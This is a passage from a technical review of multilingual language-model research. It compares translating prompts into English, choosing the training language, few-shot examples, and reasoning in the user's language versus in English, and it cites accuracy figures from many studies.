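| Yoruba | 39.0 | 61.6 | +22.6 |

The table leaves out Korean, where the model scored 36.1% without translation and 84.8% with it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model had seen very little Korean, but far more text exists in Korean than in Swahili, so a problem with the answer format seems more likely. Korean alone accounts for just over half of the 9.2-point average improvement calculated from their figures.

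Small reasoning models gain even more in languages with little text. In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, Kang and Kim (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate easy mathematics problems for Qwen3-4B. Accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.2% in Arabic, from 32.5% to 84.8% in Swahili and from 8.5% to 78.4% in Yoruba.

*PluraMath*, a 2026 mathematics benchmark, found almost no such benefit. Translating problems from underrepresented languages into a corresponding high-resource language helped one open-weight model slightly and the others not at all. Some of the models tested, such as gpt-oss-120b, are much larger than Qwen3-4B and may have understood the original problems well enough.

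Translation can do little to raise the strongest current models' scores on tests like Global-MMLU. Claude Fable 5.2 already reaches 98.5% of its English score in Yoruba, so even a perfect translation could recover only the missing 1.5%. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0%, so translation could help it more. Translation might also help more on harder tasks, where the gap is wider.

### Newer models, by task

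Models sometimes answer factual questions more accurately in the original language than in English translation. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports this result for GPT and Gemini models in every language tested, and for Llama and Mistral models in every language except Arabic. The paper attributes English's strong results in earlier studies to questions about general knowledge, which people have mostly written down in English. The commercial models tested on INCLUDE-2.0 also did better on exam questions in the original languages, although faults in the translations may explain part of that result.

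In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), translating Greek material into English raised a Llama model's accuracy at checking claims against evidence from 24.7% to 64.2%, and translating Romanian raised it from 17.9% to 50.5%. The same model scored 80% in English. Translation raised a Qwen model's accuracy by only 4 points for Greek and 8 for Romanian. Llama's scores before translation are so low that it may have had trouble with the answer format as well as the language.

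A developer can also translate only part of a prompt. *Beyond English* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) divided prompts into instructions, context, solved examples and output, and tried up to 24 combinations of English and the original language. On XNLI in Swahili, GPT-3.5's best combination scored 73%, compared with about 57% for full translation and 46% for none. When the task was to find answers in a passage, the model generally did better if the passage stayed in its original language. But the researchers picked the best of many combinations for each language, using 250 examples, so some of the advantage over translating everything or nothing is luck.

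Another option is to give the model both the original text and the English version. Mitra and Agrawal (2026) tested this on two small models in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*. On a short version of MMLU-ProX, Qwen3-4B averaged 28.6% in Urdu and Yoruba with the original text, 35.9% with English and 44.6% with both. On Belebele, English alone was best for these languages, at 85.4%, compared with 81.7% for both and 46.0% for the original. Giving Qwen both versions also often made its stated probabilities a less reliable guide to whether its answers were right.

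The same paper reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.3% on Belebele's Urdu and Yoruba questions after they were translated into English, no better than before. It scored 81.8% on questions translated into English from languages with more text. Belebele has the same questions in every language, so two good sets of English translations should give similar scores. The 44.3% probably reflects a fault in the experiment or the translations, and is poor evidence that translation doesn't help Llama.

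### Delay and price

Translation adds a step, but the delay is less noticeable when the model already takes a long time to answer. In Kang and Kim's tests, Qwen3-4B took 11.77 seconds per question without translation and 11.97 with it, because it spent most of the time reasoning. Translating with GPT-4.1, a more expensive model, roughly doubled the price, from $0.0019 to $0.0039 per question. The delay would be more noticeable with a classifier that answers at once.

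Kang and colleagues' selective translation saves some of the money but adds delay, because the model has to finish its reasoning before the detector can judge whether it misread the question. It took 14.09 seconds on average. Kang and Kim instead trained the model to ask for a translation during its reasoning. They first fine-tuned it on correct solutions with and without translation, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training favors those with higher rewards:

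| Answer | Translation | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Requested, and useful for this question | 1.1 |
| Correct | Not requested | 1.0 |
| Correct | Requested, but not useful for this question | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Either | 0 |

Translation counted as useful if it raised the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points, based on four attempts with a translation and four without. The trained model requested a translation for 20% of questions. It averaged 54.4% over four tests, compared with 44.9% for the original model and 55.4% when GPT-4.1 translated everything. It was also slightly cheaper than the original model, partly because it had learned to reason more briefly.

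The training covered only Arabic, Thai and Swahili, but the model also learned to request translations for Zulu, where accuracy on the easy problems rose from 8.0% to 87.2%. In Yoruba it reached only 56.3%, compared with 78.4% with full translation, so it must often have failed to request a translation when it needed one.

### Weak translators for the weakest languages

Languages with little text also tend to have poor machine translators, or none, largely because translators need training text too. Google Translate supported only 104 of Belebele's 122 language varieties when Intrator and colleagues ran their tests, and Artetxe and colleagues had to leave Quechua out of XCOPA because NLLB did not support it.

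Even a poor translation into English can raise a model's score. Wu and colleagues sorted questions by how closely the translation matched the original English. On the tenth with the worst translations, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 67.3% with translation and 53.2% without. Most of these questions were in languages in which the model performed poorly.

But translation leaves a large part of the gap in place. After translation into English, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 61.6% on the Yoruba questions and 86.8% on the Spanish ones. Both sets contain the same questions, so the 25-point difference must come almost entirely from translation, either into Yoruba when the test was made or back into English. With GPT-4.1's translations, Qwen3-4B likewise scored 17 points lower on the Yoruba questions than on the English ones.

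### Loss of local meaning

A chat system that translates questions into English usually has to translate its answers back, and each step can discard something the next one needs. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Malay question about what people usually eat first when they break the Ramadan fast. The system translated the question correctly and answered "dates", but the last step received only that word and translated it as "tarikh", which means a calendar date. In another case, the system, reasoning in English, mistook the Portuguese dish chanfana for a Spanish one and gave its main ingredient as lamb instead of goat.

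Their remedy is to give the last step the original question, its English translation and the reasoning, so that it can correct the answer. They tested this with three models on ten benchmarks. It significantly improved results in 18 of the 30 combinations, made no significant difference in 10 and worsened results in 2. Results improved most consistently on open-ended questions, and the original question alone provided most of the benefit.

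Lost local terms are a minor part of the problem for small models. Mazumder and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to check the first translation step, and it classified 65% of GPT-4o-mini's translations as faithful, 40% of Llama 3.1 8B's and 27% of Mistral 7B's. Mistranslated cultural terms made up only 1% to 2% of each model's output. Far more often, the models left out part of the question, changed a condition or invented content.

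The losses can also affect systems in which models pass work to one another. *Translating the Translator* (2026) describes a two-model system in which the first model's message reached the second either in the user's language or in English. Using English lowered accuracy by up to 30.6 points for languages such as Hindi and Chinese. The score counted only exact matches with the reference answer, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct but worded differently.

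## The language of task training and of reasoning

After pretraining, developers usually train models on tasks using mostly English examples. Most open reasoning models also write their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question. English is often not the best training language for fine-tuned encoders. Reasoning models are still most accurate when they reason in English, but in experiments from 2026 the average advantage was only a few points once the models had enough training in the user's language.

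### What English fine-tuning wears away

Keung and colleagues suspected that mBERT loses some of its ability in other languages while it trains on English. Guo, Liang and colleagues looked for this in XLM-R by measuring its transfer gap every hundred updates during fine-tuning (*Analyzing and Reducing the Performance Gap in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, 2023). The gap widened sharply in the first fifth of training and slowly after that.

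The gap can widen without any forgetting if English improves faster than other languages. Better evidence of forgetting comes from training on a much larger task, 12 million English pairs of questions and passages from a search engine. Accuracy in other languages first rose and then fell, while accuracy in English kept rising.

Forgetting does not appear to explain the whole gap, because freezing most of the network should then remove it. When Guo and colleagues trained only the last layer, the gap on XNLI was still about 9 points, and average accuracy fell from 74.7% to 60.5% because the model had too few trainable parameters to learn the task well.

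Their remedy slows changes in the lower layers, which matter most for transfer, and speeds up some changes in the top two layers. On XNLI it raised non-English accuracy from 74.0% to 74.9%, but English accuracy rose by almost as much, so the gap narrowed only from 10.8 to 10.7 points. The gap narrowed by 1.3 points on finding names in text and by 1.0 on question answering. Preventing forgetting therefore closes little of the gap, although forgetting does occur.

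### German or Russian instead of English

Turc, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*, asked whether English was the right training language in the first place. They fine-tuned mBERT and mT5, a model that writes its answers as text, on each of XNLI's 15 languages in turn. The non-English training sets were machine translations of the English one. For a source language S and a target language T, they calculated:

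relative score = (accuracy in T after training on S) / (accuracy in T after training on T)

Training in English averaged 91.3% on this measure with mBERT and 95.6% with mT5. The table shows how some other training languages differed from English, in percentage points.

| Training language | mBERT | mT5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German | +2.0 | +2.2 |
| Russian | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| Spanish | +1.8 | +1.4 |
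| Chinese | −0.1 | +2.8 |
| Swahili | −2.9 | +0.5 |
| Urdu | −11.4 | −0.7 |

German's advantage is still about 2 points when the scores in English and German are excluded. Training on German helped most in languages such as Hindi, Urdu and Thai, but it lowered scores in Swahili with mBERT. In question answering, training on Russian beat training on English by 2.8 points with mBERT but lost to it by 4.2 points with mT5, averaged over languages other than English, German and Russian. Turc and colleagues could not explain the difference, though it disappeared in a version of mT5 that they pretrained briefly on equal amounts of every language.

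Artetxe and colleagues had found that training on translated text helps with XNLI's translated test items, which may explain why a machine translation was better training material than the original. Turc and colleagues tried to rule out such effects by training on small sets that people had translated. German still beat English, by 1.2 points with the human translations and 0.6 with machine translations of the same items.

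That rules out a quirk of machine translation, but some of German's advantage may still come from training on translated text, even text translated by people, rather than from German itself. A comparison with English training data translated into another language and back would help separate the two, but it is missing.

### A few examples in the target language

Developers can also add a few labelled examples in the target language, which often takes only minutes or hours. In *From Zero to Hero*, Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned encoders on English and then on a few target-language examples. Adding as few as ten sentences raised dependency parsing accuracy by up to 40 points in some languages.

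After training only in English, mBERT scored 91.2% on this task in English, about 77% in Swedish and 31% in Japanese. The extra examples improved results on all five tasks in the study, with the largest gains in languages that differ greatly from English and have little pretraining text.

Guo and colleagues tried the same idea, mixing 5, 10 or 20 examples per language into the English training data. The scores are averages over all the test languages.

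| Examples per language | Finding names | Inference (XNLI) | Question answering (MLQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 61.3 | 74.7 | 64.7 |
| 5 | 68.1 | 75.1 | 64.8 |
| 10 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 64.8 |
| 20 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 64.9 |

Twenty examples added 11 points on finding names, less than a point on inference and almost nothing on question answering. This is probably in part because a sentence in a name-finding task has a label for every word, while an XNLI sentence pair has only one label. Lauscher and colleagues also found that transfer on inference and question answering depended heavily on how much text in the target language the encoder was pretrained on. Twenty examples can help a model apply a task in Swahili but are too few for it to learn much of the language.

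### Instruction tuning in many languages

Multilingual instruction tuning does something similar for generative models, with many tasks at once. BLOOM is an open model pretrained on 46 languages. Its developers tuned it on a large collection of tasks in those languages to create BLOOMZ. *BLOOM+1* (Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) tested how to add a language missing from BLOOM's pretraining data.

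Yong and colleagues tuned one copy of the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM on Russian tasks only, and another on the full multilingual collection with the Russian tasks added. The Russian-only model hardly improved on the untuned model in Russian. The multilingual one did better than the original BLOOMZ on inference and story completion, at least with the best prompt. They think the Russian tasks alone were too few and too similar. A model apparently learns to follow instructions from the variety of tasks, and much of that variety can come from other languages.

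Training small added layers in a 560-million-parameter BLOOMZ on ordinary German text lowered its median accuracy on German XNLI from about 38.5% to 33%, which is chance, because the model lost its ability to follow the prompts. Layers trained in the untuned BLOOM and then moved into BLOOMZ did not have this effect, so the order of language training and task training matters.

### Reasoning in the user's language

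Reasoning models need further training on long written solutions, and nearly all the available ones are in English. Researchers call it native reasoning when a model reasons in the language of the question, and English-pivoted reasoning when it reasons in English and then answers in the user's language.

Early results for native reasoning were poor. Barua and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Switching from English-pivoted to native reasoning lowered its score by an average of 28.8 points. In all nine languages, the model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter version working entirely in English. In a 70-billion-parameter version, 11.3% of the errors in native reasoning were failures to produce usable text, such as endless repetition, compared with 0.7% of those in English-pivoted reasoning.

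Extra training on mathematics can make a model worse at reasoning in languages other than English. Qwen2.5-Math is a version of Qwen2.5 trained on over a trillion more tokens of mathematical text in English and Chinese. After both models were fine-tuned identically on English solutions, Qwen2.5-Math scored 21.2% on a set of competition problems when it reasoned in French, compared with 67.2% for Qwen2.5. It also scored lower when it reasoned in Chinese, at 39.8% compared with 76.2%, despite the extra Chinese training text. Its English-pivoted scores were slightly higher on average.

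Training on solutions in the target language helped where the model was weakest. When Barua and colleagues replaced 20,000 English solutions with 1,000 translated ones, native accuracy on MMLU-ProX rose from 15.5% to 34.0% in Telugu but fell from 66.2% to 59.5% in French. Translated solutions also generally worked better than ones DeepSeek-R1 wrote directly in the target language.

### Native reasoning with ten billion tokens

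Lasbordes and colleagues suspected that the large gaps came from too little native training. In 2026 they used Google's Gemma 3 27B to translate about 500,000 English problems with long solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming, into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili.

For each language, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on 10 to 11 billion tokens each. The questions and answers were in that language for both copies, but the reasoning was in that language for one and in English for the other, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reasoning language. Another model, trained entirely in English, served as a reference.

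The table shows each language's average accuracy across five tests: Peter and colleagues' corrected MGSM, a short version of Global-MMLU, graduate-level science questions, AIME problems and programming. The gaps are differences between unrounded scores.

| Language | Native (%) | English-pivoted (%) | Native reasoning gap (points) | English-trained model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 72.4 | 75.0 | 2.7 | 74.3 |
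| German | 72.6 | 75.7 | 3.1 | 73.5 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.3 | 1.9 | 74.4 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 73.9 | 3.1 | 66.5 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 70.5 | 3.5 | 38.0 |

The gap of 1.9 to 3.5 points is far smaller than the earlier ones, though averaging over five tests exaggerates the difference. On AIME alone, native reasoning lowered scores by 5 to 8 points in the four larger languages and by 12 in Swahili. Barua and colleagues had fine-tuned the same base model on English solutions only, and their AIME gaps were about 15 points in French and 24 in Swahili, so native training roughly halved the gap on hard mathematics. The absolute change in Swahili is much larger. Native reasoning solved 0.3% of AIME problems in the earlier study and 47.7% in the later one, although the two teams used somewhat different translations and the later models had far more training data.

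The Swahili row also shows how much the language of the training questions matters. The English-trained model scored 38.0% and the model that learned to reason in Swahili scored 67.0%, but the English-pivoted model, which saw Swahili questions and answers and reasoned in English, did better than both. Most of the improvement must therefore come from training on Swahili questions and answers. In French, German and Spanish, where Qwen3 was already strong, the English-trained model did slightly better than the one that learned to reason in the tested language.

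Machine translation errors in the solutions may account for some of the remaining gap, since they mainly affect the native models. Lasbordes and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound. The native models were also trained on fewer distinct examples, about 401,000 against 468,000 in the case of Swahili, because the researchers dropped solutions that were too long and Swahili takes more tokens.

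### Layer Swap

Layer Swap builds on the observation that training in different languages changes a model's middle layers in similar ways. To measure this, the researchers subtracted the base model's weights from each trained model's weights, layer by layer, and compared the differences:

update = trained weights − base weights

In layers 13 to 22 of the model's 36 (numbered from 0), the updates for two languages had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Similarity was low in the earliest and latest layers.

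This suggested that the middle layers do the reasoning and the outer ones handle the language. Layer Swap therefore copies the middle layers from the English-trained model, which reasons best, and leaves the others unchanged. This takes a single step, with no further training. In the French model, for example, layers 13 to 22 come from the English-trained model, while layers 0 to 12 and 23 to 35 stay unchanged. Copying only early layers brought little improvement, and copying layers beyond 22 made the model stop reasoning in French.

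The same layers worked for German, Spanish and Swahili. In Chinese, about 60% of the solutions switched to English partway through, so the researchers copied only layers 13 to 20. After that, all five models reasoned in the intended language almost every time.

| Language | Accuracy after the swap (%) | Share of the gap closed, all five tests | Share closed, AIME only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 74.7 | 89% | 48% |
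| German | 75.2 | 83% | 50% |
| Spanish | 74.8 | All of it | 46% |
| Chinese | 71.6 | 27% | 25% |
| Swahili | 69.1 | 60% | 22% |

The last column, calculated from the published scores, is less favorable to the swap. In French, the swapped model beat the English-pivoted one on MGSM, 97.4% to 94.5%, which offsets much of its remaining deficit on AIME. On the problems that need the most reasoning, the swap closed at most half of the gap.

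The English layers seem to matter. When Lasbordes and colleagues copied the middle layers from the Chinese or German model into the French one, accuracy didn't improve. They connect this with the English-like states that other researchers have found in the middle layers of generative models. A simpler explanation is that only the English-trained model learned from original solutions instead of machine translations, so its middle layers may just be better trained. Testing a donor model trained on solutions originally written in Chinese would help separate the two explanations.

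The researchers chose the layers by trying different ranges on the French tests themselves, which may slightly exaggerate the French result. They found a similar pattern in French with SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model from another family, where native reasoning scored 53.6%, the swap 55.0% and English-pivoted reasoning 55.5%.

### English questions are still easier

The Spanish, German and French models scored 1.3 to 1.4 points higher when the questions were in English and the reasoning was still in their own languages. The Chinese model scored 3.7 points higher and the Swahili model 5.5. None of them was trained on English at this stage, so they must have retained their ability to understand it from pretraining.

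Most of the Swahili difference comes from one test, the short Global-MMLU, where the Swahili model scored 62.0% with Swahili questions and 79.0% with English ones, a difference of 17 points. On the other four tests the difference was only 2 to 4 points. The English-pivoted model scored 66.0% on the Swahili version of Global-MMLU, so on this test asking the questions in English raised the score about four times as much as reasoning in English did.

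This pattern supports Kang and colleagues' view that models often fail because they misread the question. Knowledge questions cover many subjects and use more specialized words than school mathematics, so models have more to misread. But the same pattern would appear if the translated questions contained errors, or if models recalled knowledge more easily from English wording.

### Reinforcement learning beyond English

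Lasbordes and colleagues trained their models to imitate written solutions. Many developers follow this kind of training with reinforcement learning. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method, the model writes several answers to each problem and a program scores them. Training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.

Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, applied it to nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families. They trained a separate copy of each model in each of 11 languages, plus one copy on all 11 together. The models trained on 62 kinds of automatically generated puzzles, which got harder as a model improved.

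A correct answer earned 1 point, plus half a point for following the answer format and another half for reasoning in the chosen language, which was English in some runs and the puzzle's language in others. A wrong answer earned nothing, even if the reasoning was fluent and in the chosen language. When that language was Swahili, a correct, well-formatted answer earned 2 points with Swahili reasoning and 1.5 with English reasoning, so the model learned to prefer reasoning in Swahili.

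Every model scored higher on average when it reasoned in English. In the languages used for training, the advantage of English ranged from 1.3 to 4.1 points across models, close to what Lasbordes and colleagues found with a different method and different tests. The advantage was much larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, German, Chinese or Japanese. Some combinations of model, task and language did far worse than the average. For example, the smallest Gemma model lost more than 10 points on easy mathematics when it reasoned in Spanish, Thai or Swahili.

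The averages for different models don't cover the same languages. A reward can only strengthen behavior a model already shows sometimes, so Dobler and colleagues rewarded native reasoning only where at least 2.5% of a model's initial attempts used the language. For SmolLM3 and most of the Qwen3 models that already had reasoning training, only Chinese qualified. The evidence on Swahili, Telugu and Bengali therefore comes from Gemma and from Qwen3's untuned base models.

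The language of the puzzles can be chosen separately from the language of reasoning. The next table shows how many points the models gained over their starting accuracy, with English reasoning throughout. "Familiar" means new puzzles of the kinds used in training.

| Tested in | Familiar, trained in that language | Familiar, trained in English | New kinds, trained in that language | New kinds, trained in English |
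| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 25.6 | 21.8 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Bengali | 30.7 | 22.7 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 18.9 | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 17.3 | 7.4 | 5.9 |

Training in Swahili beat training in English by 15 points on familiar puzzles but by only 1.5 points on new kinds. Much of the benefit seems to come from learning how those familiar puzzles are worded in Swahili. General puzzle-solving skills carried over well from one language to another. Training on all 11 languages was a reasonable compromise, but on familiar puzzles it did worse in each language than training on that language alone.

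Training outside English also lowered some scores. Qwen3-4B, which already had reasoning training, lost an average of 15.7 points on hard mathematics in the language it trained on and 20.7 points in the others. Training on English puzzles mostly prevented such losses, while training on a mixture of languages did so less reliably. Dobler and colleagues left out a common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point and might have limited the losses. They also ran each combination only once, so an isolated bad result could be due to chance.

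### Accuracy or readable reasoning

The main argument for native reasoning is that people can check it. If a model gives a student in Dar es Salaam a wrong answer and shows its reasoning in English, the student may be unable to find the mistake. *MET* (2026), which covers moral questions, makes native reasoning its default because users can check only reasoning they understand.

The easiest way to make a model reason in a language other than English is to ask for it in the prompt, but this lowers accuracy. In the *MET* experiments, such a prompt lowered the score by an average of 2.17 points. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, found that prompting for English reasoning gave equal or better accuracy, especially in languages with little text and on science questions.

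After training, the *MET* model reasoned in the user's language about 90% of the time, up from less than 1%, and scored 1.23 points higher. The paper presents this as an end to the trade-off, but it compares a trained model with an untrained one, so the improvement could come from learning the task. Lasbordes and colleagues avoided this problem by training an English-pivoted model on the same questions, and found that reasoning in the user's language still lowered accuracy.

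*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) argues that developers shouldn't accept English-only reasoning as the norm, but concedes that even the best large models trained for native reasoning don't always stay in the user's language. It also isn't obvious that models should copy English reasoning step by step in another language. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) measured features of written solutions in ten languages and found that most were associated with higher accuracy, but some were associated with lower accuracy in certain languages. A reward based on good English solutions could therefore favor the wrong features in other languages.

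Native reasoning can also use more tokens. In the training data of Lasbordes and colleagues, examples averaged 10,848 tokens in English, about the same in Chinese, 26% more in French and 49% more in Swahili. A developer could instead let the model reason in English and translate the reasoning for the user. That would keep the higher accuracy on hard problems, but the user would be checking a translation, which may contain its own mistakes.

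Whether reasoning in the user's language lowers accuracy depends on the problem. On MGSM's school mathematics, the Swahili model that reasoned in Swahili scored 93.2%, while the one that reasoned in English scored 89.7%, so a student with ordinary homework can have readable reasoning without losing accuracy. On AIME problems, the model that reasoned in Swahili scored 47.7%, compared with 59.7% for the one that reasoned in English.
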